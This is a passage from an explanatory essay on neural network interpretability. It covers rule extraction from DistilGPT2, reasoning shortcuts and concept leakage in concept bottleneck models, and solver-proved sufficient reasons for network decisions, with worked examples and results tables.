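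Including the teacher's errors in the training data barely changes this, raising agreement on the test tweets only from 71.0% to 72.0%. The main limit is probably how much of the teacher's behavior such a small circuit can capture. It does capture more than a bag of words, since on 2,000 tweets from other tasks, not used in the conversion, the circuit agreed with the teacher 62.3% of the time and the bag of words 42.8%.

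Fidelity is higher when only some of the blocks are converted. With only the last block of DistilGPT2 converted, the hybrid agrees with the teacher on 89.9% of the test tweets, and its accuracy of 75.9% is slightly higher than the teacher's. With three blocks converted, agreement is 82.3%. In both cases, the rules explain only the converted blocks, and their inputs are states that the remaining blocks compute with ordinary weights.

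## Do the symbols in a logic layer mean what their labels say?

A rule such as "shadow or fluid" is easy to read mostly because its labels are familiar words. The program that applies the rule only combines two numbers with an OR, so it would give the same outputs if the engineers had called the numbers K7 and Q2.

John Wentworth (2022) uses this point in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* to argue that logical and probabilistic models are no easier to interpret than deep networks. His example is a diagram of causes in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look very clear, but the mathematics never uses them. The same equations could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how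 these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If you replace "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings, the model stays the same, but readers can no longer tell what it is about.

Wentworth accepts that such a model is useful for problems other than linking its symbols to the world, but he thinks interpretability is about that link. When researchers find a neuron that responds to trees, they connect part of the network to something outside it. A variable labelled "tree" needs the same investigation, and the label doesn't help. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because nobody thinks they understand an unlabelled unit.

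### What is left without the labels

One commenter on the essay replied that the number of parts still matters, because a logical model that needs five unlabelled parts is easier to understand than a deep network that needs 5,000. If the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion, the commenter said, neither would be easy to understand. Another commenter doubted that logical models would stay small, arguing that a model can have far fewer parameters only if people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support more detail. The trained circuits fit this view, since five gates were enough for a checkerboard but the best circuit for photographs had 61 million.

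It also helps to know how symbols combine, even without knowing what they mean. A reader of "K7 or Q2" knows that either one is enough, and that switching K7 off changes nothing while Q2 is on. But the formula doesn't provide a useful reason, just as the bank's rule about V3 and V7 didn't. A wrong label can do more harm than no label, because a reader who sees only "K7" knows they still have to find out what it means.

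Wentworth goes too far, though, in claiming that we are no more able to check a labelled variable than a neuron. The test is the same, but with a label we know which unit to test and what to test it for. In an ordinary network, someone first has to find the unit that responds to trees, if there is one. So it makes sense to treat a label as a hypothesis. How much evidence there is for it depends largely on how the model learned the concept.

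In 2020 Browne and Swift argued that there can be no explanation without semantics. They were criticising counterfactuals such as "with an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan", which don't show what happens inside the network. They concluded that researchers must either extract the meaning of the hidden layers or concede defeat. Walid Saba, writing for Communications of the ACM, recommends conceding defeat. He argues that a representation has meaning only if we can break it back down into its parts. Symbolic systems keep a record of how they combined their symbols, but a neuron's inputs can't be recovered from its activation, because infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could produce a value such as 0.87.

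This is a weak argument against explaining a network's decision, because anyone with full access to the network also has the inputs and the weights. Logic has the same limitation. If we know only that "a or b" is true, we can't tell whether a, b or both are true. We have to keep their values to find out, and we can keep a network's activations too. Browne and Swift's own claim is harder to dismiss. Tracing a decision back through a formula ends at a symbol such as "red light", and the explanation fails if that symbol doesn't stand for red lights.

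### Right actions from wrong concepts

In one common design, engineers write the rules and train the concept network only on the final answers, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this leads to reasoning shortcuts, where the model follows the rules and predicts correctly but uses the wrong concepts. Its main example uses BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images labelled with what the car should do. In a simplified version, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise.

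Suppose the concept network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the network swaps the two concepts, the probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1, which is also 0.92. The loss depends only on this result, so it does not favor the correct version, no matter how many images the network trains on.

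We can write this more generally. Let g be the true concept values, such as (1,0) for a pedestrian and no red light. Let α(g) be the values that the concept network reports, and let β be the rule that turns concept values into an action. The model predicts every action correctly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The correct α leaves every g unchanged. Any other α that satisfies the equation is a reasoning shortcut. The table shows two of them, with the pedestrian first and the red light second.

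| True values | Action | Correct | Concepts swapped | Every danger is a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | go | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | stop | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | stop | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | stop | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

In this case, only (0,0) leads to "go", so the network has to report it correctly. It can report each of the three "stop" combinations as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments. One is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In general, M combinations with the same output contribute a factor of M to the power M. XOR has two combinations for each output, so it has 2² × 2² = 16 assignments, of which 15 are wrong. If the driving example also includes a green light, and the car goes only when the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, then seven of the eight combinations mean "stop" and the number of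 assignments rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

These counts assume that the concept network can learn any function of the image, and they don't show which assignment training will find. Restricting the network can remove many shortcuts. Suppose one detector receives only the pixels showing the traffic light and another receives only those showing the people. Since (0,0) must give "go", both have to output 0 when there is nothing to detect. Since (1,0) and (0,1) must give "stop", each has to output 1 for its own object, so no shortcut is left. With XOR, one shortcut remains even if the same detector processes each input separately, because it can output 1 for every 0 and 0 for every 1. For real dashcam images, this restriction also requires knowing which pixels show a person, which takes either boxes drawn by hand or another network that will also make mistakes.

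Swapping the concepts for pedestrians and red lights doesn't affect the car's actions as long as the rule stays the same, but it makes the explanations false. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its stated reason is a red light. The actions can also go wrong if someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. With the concepts swapped, it would drive on in an emergency even if there was a pedestrian in the road.

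Models that also learn their rules can go wrong in even more ways, because a wrong rule can make up for a wrong concept. For example, "red light" could stand for a clear road while the model learns the rule "stop unless there is a red light". Labelling the concepts during training would correct the meaning of "red light", but Marconato and colleagues warn that the model may still learn the wrong rule.

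### What it costs to prevent shortcuts

Reasoning shortcuts appear regularly in tests, but how common they are in real applications is hard to know. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained four kinds of logic-based model on pairs of handwritten digits. The models learned only from the sum of each pair, and the data contained only some of the possible pairs. The models identified between 3% and 13% of the digits correctly, while guessing would give about 10%.

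Andolfi and Giunchiglia's remedy needs only a few labelled images. The network turns each labelled image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each concept to get that concept's prototype. It compares a new image with every prototype and computes the concept probabilities as a softmax of the negative squared distances. If two concepts are at squared distances of 1 and 3, the closer one gets a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88. Training therefore has to satisfy the rules while keeping images near the labelled examples they resemble.

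For comparison, ordinary versions of the models were also pretrained on the labelled images. For the digits and shapes, the pretraining data also included more than 150 altered copies of these images. The first two rows show concept accuracy across the models tested. The driving row shows one model's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Labelled images | No concept labels | Pretraining | Prototypes |
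|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits | 10 | 3–13% | 33–64% | 95–98% |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 9 | 35–39% | 90–92% | 91–94% |
| Driving | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The result in the first row took very little labelling, just one image per digit. In the second row, pretraining worked almost as well. The prototypes also improved the final predictions there, so the original models hadn't fully learned the task, and some of their wrong concepts weren't shortcuts in the strict sense. The method also needs a labelled example of every concept. When one concept on the shapes task had no labelled image, the best model's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and when two had none, it fell to 0.42.

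The driving result is much weaker. Each of the 126 images needed 21 yes-or-no labels, 2,646 in total, but the score was only 0.16. The improvement was also smaller than the variation in scores between runs. Dashcam images contain many objects at once, and a pedestrian can look very different from one scene to the next, so a prototype is probably a poor summary.

Other remedies mostly worked only in combination. On the digits, Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried training the models to reconstruct the image from the concepts, encouraging them to use a wider range of concept values, and labelling every 4 and 9 in the data. None of these alone gave an F1 score above 0.55. Combining all three gave scores of 0.98 and 0.95 for two models but only 0.35 for the third.

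Sometimes better training examples are enough to make the symbols match their labels. Marconato and colleagues consider a model trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then does the same for 3 and 2.

They also suggest training the model to predict the product as well as the sum, which they say leaves only the correct reading. But in their example, a model that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets the same sums and products. Training the model to predict which digit in each pair is larger would settle the order. Each extra task needs its own labels, though these may be easier to collect than labels for the concepts.

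More images can't separate "pedestrian" from "red light" in this way, because the shortcuts fit every possible combination. One option is to add a rule that red and green lights are never on together. If the data include pedestrians at green lights, a network that reports a red light for every pedestrian would then break the rule in those scenes. Another option is to get concept labels from a large pretrained model, which is cheaper than paying people to label. But Marconato and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which such models got even basic visual concepts wrong. According to their survey, no remedy tested on the driving data, including labelling the concepts, removes every shortcut.

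### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept can match its label almost perfectly and still carry information that the label doesn't mention. Researchers call this leakage, and Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

leakage = (accuracy with the model's concept values) − (best possible accuracy with the true concepts),

or 0 if that is negative. In one of their tests, a model sorts photographs of clothing into ten classes using eight concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", and no other concept tells them apart. Even someone who knew all the true concepts could only guess between the three, and the best possible accuracy across the ten classes is 60%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 91.2%, so its leakage was 31.2 percentage points.

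The decimals can carry the extra information. Suppose the concept network gives "tops" a value of 0.91 for T-shirts, 0.95 for pullovers and 0.99 for shirts. All three values correctly mean "yes", but the class network can use the differences to tell the classes apart. A person reading the explanation sees "tops" in every case and can't tell why the outputs differ. A formula that rounds the values to 0 or 1 also loses the differences, so leakage can lower its fidelity.

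Kalampalikis and colleagues compared several ways to stop this. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 100 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 96.7 | 91.2 |
| Only true-or-false concept values, two versions | 98.9 in both | 52.3 and 57.7 |
| Each class uses only its own concepts | 99.1 | 57.1 |
| The same, plus a separate path for other information | 99.1 | 92.4 |

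True-or-false values remove the decimals, and accuracy stayed below the 60% limit in both versions. For the fourth row, the researchers specified in advance which concepts matter for each class and removed all other connections. Accuracy again stayed below the limit, even though the concept values could still vary between 0 and 1. When the researchers specified only how the concepts relate to each other and let every class use all of them, leakage was 30 points. Requiring the values of related concepts to add up to 1 reduced it to about 8 points.

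A concept can carry extra information even when leakage by this definition is 0. If the true concepts are enough for 100% accuracy, no model can exceed that accuracy, whatever its concept values contain. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the extra information directly. They leave some properties out of the concept list and train two networks to predict them, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts plus the model's concept layer. The more the second network improves on the first, the more information the layer carries beyond the true concepts.

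Almudévar and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a concept value for containing the concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. On Shapes3D, a set of artificial images, knowing the concept layer's values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was neither a concept nor relevant to the task. The researchers therefore add a penalty that pulls each concept value towards a fixed target, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The next table compares ordinary concept models with models trained with the strictest version of this penalty. "Extra information" is the share of uncertainty removed about omitted properties that are relevant to the task.

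| Data | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, strict | Class accuracy, ordinary | Class accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, images of simple objects | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are striking, but the researchers deliberately chose concepts for those tests that give little information about the answer. On birds and animals there was much less extra information, though about as much as in an ordinary network without concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed hardly any of the extra information. Concept accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less on all three sets of photographs, so someone who checked only that figure would have noticed almost nothing.

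### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage would make these models impractical. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If the list for a set of animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. In an experiment on the bird data, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy than others as the number of concepts fell. The paper calls leakage benign if it makes up for missing concepts and people can still improve the model's answers by correcting its concepts. It reports that models can achieve this if training also minimises their errors when all the concepts have their correct values.

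The paper also answers the usual objections to leaky models. Critics who call these models uninterpretable rarely define interpretability in a measurable way. Other deep networks also learn spurious patterns, so that risk isn't unique to leaky models. If the concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

The last reply doesn't account for how leakage affects the explanation. In the clothing example, a model without leakage gives the same output for every photograph with the same concepts. It is often wrong, but it used only "tops" to choose between the classes. The leaky model gives different outputs for two photographs with the same stated concepts, so its explanation leaves out whatever made the difference. Leakage may be a good way to get an accurate model that people can adjust, but it makes the concepts a less faithful explanation.

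One possible compromise is to send the missing information along a separate path, as the last model in the clothing table does. Kalampalikis and colleagues switched this path off at random during training so that the model would use the concepts where it could. The path's output hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, but it varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts. The path itself remains unexplained, and Espinosa Zarlenga counts such paths as a form of leakage, but people can at least see where the concepts are not enough.

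### What happens when a person corrects a concept

Usefully, a person can correct a concept in these models by hand. A radiologist who sees a bone spur that the concept network missed can set "bone spur" to true, and the class network then recalculates the output. A concept value stored before the sigmoid would have to be infinite to represent exactly true, so engineers usually set it to a high value from the training data, such as the 95th percentile.

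With leakage, correcting a model's concept values can make its output worse. In the clothing test, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 91% to about 60% as people corrected more of its concept values. Replacing 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 with the same number removes the differences the class network was using. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the errors of ordinary concept models. With a mild or moderate version of their penalty, corrections helped more than they did in the other models. On the animal data, where there was little extra information to begin with, all the methods responded about equally well to corrections.

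Espinosa Zarlenga treats a model's response to corrections as a practical test of whether it uses its concepts properly. The test is good for models that weren't specially trained for it. If training specifically rewarded good answers after corrections, passing shows that the model can use correct concept values, but it may still rely on leaked information when nobody makes corrections.

Correcting a model's concepts can also fail to reveal a reasoning shortcut. Suppose the driving model has swapped its concepts and reports a red light where there is only a pedestrian. A person switches "red light" off and "pedestrian" on, and the rule still gives "stop". The correction tests only the rule applied to the concepts, which was already right. To test the concept network, someone has to change the image, for example by removing the pedestrian, and see which concept changes.

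### How to check what a symbol stands for

The most direct check compares the concept values with human labels on images that the model hasn't seen. A few dozen images with a pedestrian and no red light are enough to catch a complete swap, because the model will get the concepts wrong on nearly all of them. Smaller errors take more images to detect. If a concept is right on all of 100 randomly chosen images, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3% on images of the same kind. Rare combinations of concepts need separate tests.

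Engineers can use the same labels to test for leakage. They can train a simple model on the true concepts and see whether the full model is more accurate. They can also look for pairs of images with the same rounded concept values but different outputs, since the stated concepts can't explain why those outputs differ.

Training several concept networks and comparing them helps when labels are scarce. Marconato and colleagues' method, bears, trains 5 to 10 networks and encourages them to find different solutions that all predict the actions correctly. If one network classifies pedestrians as red lights and another does the opposite, the averaged values for both concepts will be uncertain, while "green light" stays certain. People can then label the uncertain concepts first. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have made the same mistake.

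Finally, the tests should include images in which things that usually occur together appear separately. Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that a concept network with high concept accuracy may still rely on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. If most pedestrians in the training data are on crossings, a "pedestrian" concept could respond to white stripes, just as the X-ray network could rely on a hospital's stamp instead of a shadow on the lung. Pictures of empty crossings and of people on roads without crossings would reveal this problem, which ordinary test images would rarely expose.

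## Can a logical explanation of a decision be proved correct?

The labels on a network's inputs are usually more reliable than the labels on its concepts. If an input is a patient's age, for example, we already know what the number means. Another approach is therefore to prove statements about how an ordinary network's output depends on its inputs, without changing the network or adding a logic layer. These statements are about the network itself, not a simplified copy of it.

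### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses machine learning to accept or reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects all such papers. This is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Or the editor could say that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. This is close to a contrastive explanation, a set of inputs that can be changed to alter the output while all the others stay the same. No smaller part of the set can be enough by itself.

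Take the classifier (a and b) or c, with all three inputs equal to 1. The output is 1.

| Inputs fixed at 1 | Can the output still become 0? |
|---|---|
| a | yes, if b and c are 0 |
| b | yes, if a and c are 0 |
| c | no |
| a and b | no |

The sets {c} and {a, b} are therefore sufficient reasons. Both are minimal, even though {c} is shorter, because removing any input from either set would make it insufficient. The set {a, c} is also sufficient, but it is not minimal because a is unnecessary.

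No single change alters the output, but switching off both a and c does, and so does switching off both b and c. The contrastive explanations are therefore {a, c} and {b, c}.

Each family determines the other through its minimal hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a family. To hit both {c} and {a, b}, a set needs c and either a or b, so the minimal hitting sets are {a, c} and {b, c}, which are the contrastive explanations. In the other direction, a set that hits both {a, c} and {b, c} needs either c or both a and b, which gives back {c} and {a, b}. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes this as a general result for classifiers. It holds because a set of fixed inputs is sufficient exactly when no contrastive explanation lies entirely among the inputs left free.

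Finding a sufficient reason can also remove unnecessary conditions from a path through a decision tree. Marques-Silva discusses a tree for noughts and crosses in which one path tests five squares, although ×s in the top right and bottom right corners are enough to guarantee the output.

### How a solver finds a reason

For a network with many inputs, nobody can check every combination. Researchers instead use a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that there are none. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, show the encoding on a network with three inputs between 0 and 4, two hidden units and two classes:

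h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

y₁ = h₁ − 4h₂

y₂ = −h₁ + 4h₂

For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so y₁ is 5, y₂ is −5, and the network assigns it to class 1. To explain this decision, a program gives the solver the four equations, the ranges of the inputs, and the constraint y₂ > y₁, which holds only for inputs in class 2. With all three inputs fixed at their actual values, no solution exists. The program then frees the inputs one at a time.

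| Inputs free to vary | Solver's result | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | no solution | leaves x₁ free |
| x₁ and x₂ | (0, 4, 3) is in class 2 | fixes x₂ at 1 again |
| x₁ and x₃ | (0, 1, 0) is in class 2 | fixes x₃ at 3 again |

So x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 guarantee class 1 for every allowed value of x₁. One pass is enough to make the reason minimal, because an input that the program couldn't free earlier can't be freed later, when more inputs vary.

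The reason depends on the order, though. Starting with x₂ gives x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, and starting with x₃ gives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. All three reasons are correct.

A digit image with 784 pixels needs 784 solver calls. The program can't test each pixel separately and free all those that pass, because two inputs may each be unnecessary while the other is fixed. For example, if a, b and c are all true in (a and b) or c, changing only a or only c has no effect, but changing both does. A binary search can test groups of pixels together, which saves many calls if the reason is short.

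Each call can also be slow. A ReLU unit has two cases, so a network with 20 of them has up to 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Solvers rule out most of these by calculating bounds. If class 1 still has the highest score under pessimistic bounds, the solver has proved the output. If it doesn't, the bounds may be too loose, and the solver has to split the problem into smaller cases.

### Which models are hard to explain in this way?

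Barceló and colleagues compare models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about one decision. In the table, "easy" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. "Harder" and "hardest" problems would probably still be difficult even if a computer could solve the hard ones instantly.

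| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | easy | easy | hard |
| How small can a sufficient reason be? | hard | easy | harder |
| How few changes would alter the output? | easy | easy | hard |
| How many ways of filling in the other inputs give output 1? | easy | hardest | hardest |

The smallest sufficient reason for a linear unit's decision is easy to find. For example, the unit with weights 5, 2 and 2 and bias −2.5 has a sum of 6.5 when all inputs are on. Switching off the first input would lower the sum by 5, and switching off either of the others would lower it by 2, so we fix the first input and check the rest. Together, the other two can lower the sum by at most 4, to 2.5, which is still above 0, so the first input is a sufficient reason by itself. In a decision tree, any proposed reason is quick to check, but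 there can be exponentially many to try.

These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks, but they don't settle whether trees or linear models are easier. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. They don't claim that computation time is the right measure of interpretability. It measures how much work a computer does, and a program could quickly find a reason that would take a person all day to read.

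The order of difficulty partly reverses for explanations of the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of inputs globally sufficient if their values always determine the output. For (a and b) or c, only the set of all three inputs is globally sufficient. In trees and networks, the smallest such set is easier to find than the smallest reason for one decision, but in linear models it is harder. Bassan and colleagues also prove that the minimal global set is unique, while one decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons. The global set contains every input that can change the output, so a program can test inputs one by one without searching through combinations. In a linear model, testing even one input is hard, because it may require finding a combination of the other inputs that brings the sum close to the threshold.

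Interactions between inputs also make explanation harder. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each input and adds up the results. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the number of solver calls needed to find a smallest reason in such a model grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that if some of the small networks take several inputs, finding a smallest reason becomes as hard in the worst case as it is for ordinary networks.

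Worst cases may be rare. Marques-Silva points out that solvers for propositional logic routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, although their worst case is also exponential. Experiments are needed to find out how well this carries over to neural networks.

### How large a network can solvers handle?

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban measured this on networks of very different sizes in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). The table shows their results for standard sufficient reasons on handwritten digits. The third column gives the largest change allowed in each free pixel, where the full range from black to white is 1.

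| Hidden layers or type | ReLU units | Change allowed | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 3-layer image network | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| 7-layer image network | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |

The last row averages only three images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the computation took more than seven hours per image for the same kind of network. The network had also been trained to resist small changes to its input, which makes proofs about it easier.

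The 452 pixels are more than half of the image, but they may not all matter. The solver had 60 seconds for each question and never found a change that altered the output, so every pixel in these reasons was there because the solver had run out of time. De Palma and colleagues propose keeping the undecided pixels in a separate group and letting them vary in later tests. On the digits, the solver then found a change of output for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided, and the process took 74 minutes instead of four hours. In one image, the pixels in the first group showed clearly how the digit could turn into another one.

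Quick bounds can also save time. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each pixel could reduce the chosen class's lead and frees many pixels together if their combined effect is small enough. For a traffic sign network, it found reasons averaging 322 inputs in 7 seconds, while an established method took 185 seconds and needed 338. *FAME* also tests a network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main search took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The full procedure reports an average of 241 freed, so the reasons still contained between 548 and 783 pixels. These proofs covered only changes of less than 1% of the brightness range.

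Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid most of the splitting into cases. Their method, published in September 2026, records which hidden units are above 0 for the input in question and can require them to stay that way. In the small network above, the input (1, 1, 3) has h₁ above 0 and h₂ at 0. As long as both remain so, y₁ equals 2x₁ + x₃ and y₂ is its negative, so class 1 always wins. The explanation is the condition that keeps the units in these states:

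2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃

This covers five sixths of all possible inputs by volume, whereas x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 covers only a line. It also shows how the inputs relate to each other, which a list of fixed values can't do.

The researchers tested networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons on images and up to eight layers on medical data, with time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per decision. Encoding the network directly never finished within the limit on networks with more than four layers. Fixing all the units worked well on the medical data and traffic signs but ran into time limits on deeper networks for digits and CIFAR-10. A mixed version, which leaves free only the units that change state between the original input and a similar one in another class, was usually the fastest or second fastest. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods failed to finish.

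Some of the resulting formulas take up hundreds of megabytes, as much text as a hundred long novels. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues say that a program can turn such a formula into a picture in seconds, for example by showing how far each pixel can darken without changing the class. The picture is correct, but it shows only one of the inputs that the formula covers.

These methods have improved quickly, and proofs are now practical for small networks that use tabular data. But the largest network in the table has about 17 million parameters, far fewer than even a small language model such as DistilGPT2. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, from November 2026, still says these methods cannot handle state-of-the-art networks.

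### Can importance scores replace proofs?

Many popular tools give each input feature an importance score instead of a proved reason. LIME tries random variations of the input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values. Marques-Silva criticises such methods as logically unsound, because they rely on samples or approximations and can be wrong about untested cases. He gives the example of an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one.

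Exact Shapley values can also mislead, so better estimates wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose a function has three inputs, a, b and c, and outputs b when c is on and a when c is off. All three inputs are on. In the version of Shapley values used here, inputs not yet fixed are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The score of c is the average change in the expected output when c is fixed, taken over all six orders of fixing the inputs.

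| Fixed before c | Average output before | Average output after | Change | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| a | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 |
| b | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The changes cancel out, so c gets a score of 0, while a gets 0.125 and b gets 0.375. An input that the function ignored would also get 0, but c decides which of the other inputs counts. "b and c" is a minimal sufficient reason for the output, and switching off a and c together would change the output.

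An input can also get a nonzero score when it appears in no minimal sufficient reason. For "a or not b" with both inputs on, the only minimal sufficient reason is a, since b makes no difference while a is on. Yet b gets a score of −0.125.

These scores can be defended as measures of average effects, since b does make an output of 1 less likely when a is unknown. They also work on networks that are much too large for a solver. However, a score of 0 does not prove that an input played no part in a decision, so a bank cannot use one to show that it ignored an applicant's age.

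A program can also use LIME or SHAP scores to decide which inputs to free first, and a solver can then prove each step. Poor scores may make the resulting reason longer, but they won't make it false.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof of sufficiency covers every allowed value of the free inputs, including combinations that nobody has tested. This is a much stronger guarantee than showing that an extracted formula matches the network on a set of examples. But the proof applies only to the model in the solver, so a proof about a simplified copy of a network doesn't carry over to the original. Even an exact encoding usually assumes exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round, so the actual output could differ when two classes are almost tied.

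The guarantee also depends on how far the free inputs may vary. If each pixel can change by only 1%, a proof may show that most of the image is unnecessary, but it doesn't cover erasing that part. With a small enough range, no pixel has to stay fixed and the reason is empty. Larger ranges make the guarantee more useful but usually lead to longer reasons, and a list of 452 pixels is much too long for a person to use.

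A reason can be shorter if it allows exceptions. In (a and b) or c, fixing only a at 1 keeps the output at 1 for three of the four combinations of b and c. A 75% guarantee may be enough for some purposes, but the exact percentage is hard to calculate for a network, as the last row of the complexity table shows.

A proof covers many combinations of input values that never occur. The pixels that a reason leaves free can take values that make an image look like noise, and free entries in a medical record can describe an impossible patient. Covering such cases can make reasons longer than necessary. Suppose an X-ray network outputs "diseased" exactly when a scan has both a lung shadow and a hospital stamp, and neither ever appears without the other. A reason that holds for all four combinations of shadow and stamp must include both features. If we exclude the two combinations that never occur,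 either feature is enough.

But excluding unrealistic cases can hide what the network uses. If its decision depends only on the stamp, the shadow also counts as a sufficient reason, because every scan that occurs with a shadow also has a stamp. That explanation is provably true of all the scans that occur, even though the shadow doesn't affect the decision. Finding out what the network relies on therefore requires including unrealistic cases, though someone who wants a short guarantee for ordinary patients may prefer to leave them out.

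Finally, a proved reason may be one of many. If a unit needs at least ten of its 20 inputs to be on, and all 20 are on, each of the 184,756 groups of ten is a minimal sufficient reason. The order in which the solver frees the inputs determines which one it finds. A bank could choose an order that leads to a correct reason about income, even if another correct reason for the same refusal involves the applicant's postcode. To show that the postcode isn't part of any minimal sufficient reason, the bank would have to prove that it isn't part of any contrastive explanation, because an input appears in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation.

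Explanations that use named concepts would be easier to read than lists of pixels. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts that are enough to sustain an image network's prediction. Its guarantees require that the concepts feed into a linear layer and that their values stay within limits. The concepts come from the network's neurons, and one neuron may mix several features, so a concept's name can be wrong even when the proof is correct.

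## Does a formula that fits a decision say why it was made?

A solver that finds a sufficient reason derives a network's output from a few facts about the input. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought scientific explanations were derivations like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the best-known version, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave in 1948. The event being explained must follow logically from the explaining statements, which must be true and include at least one law of nature that the derivation needs. For example, an astronomer can derive the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. On this view, the derivation explains the position because anyone who knew these facts would have expected Mars to be there.

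An explanation based on an extracted rule has the same form. The network outputs "diseased" for every scan with a shadow or fluid, and this scan has fluid, so the network outputs "diseased". If the rule's fidelity is 99.5%, the first statement isn't quite true, but Hempel also accepted statistical explanations, which only have to make the event highly probable.

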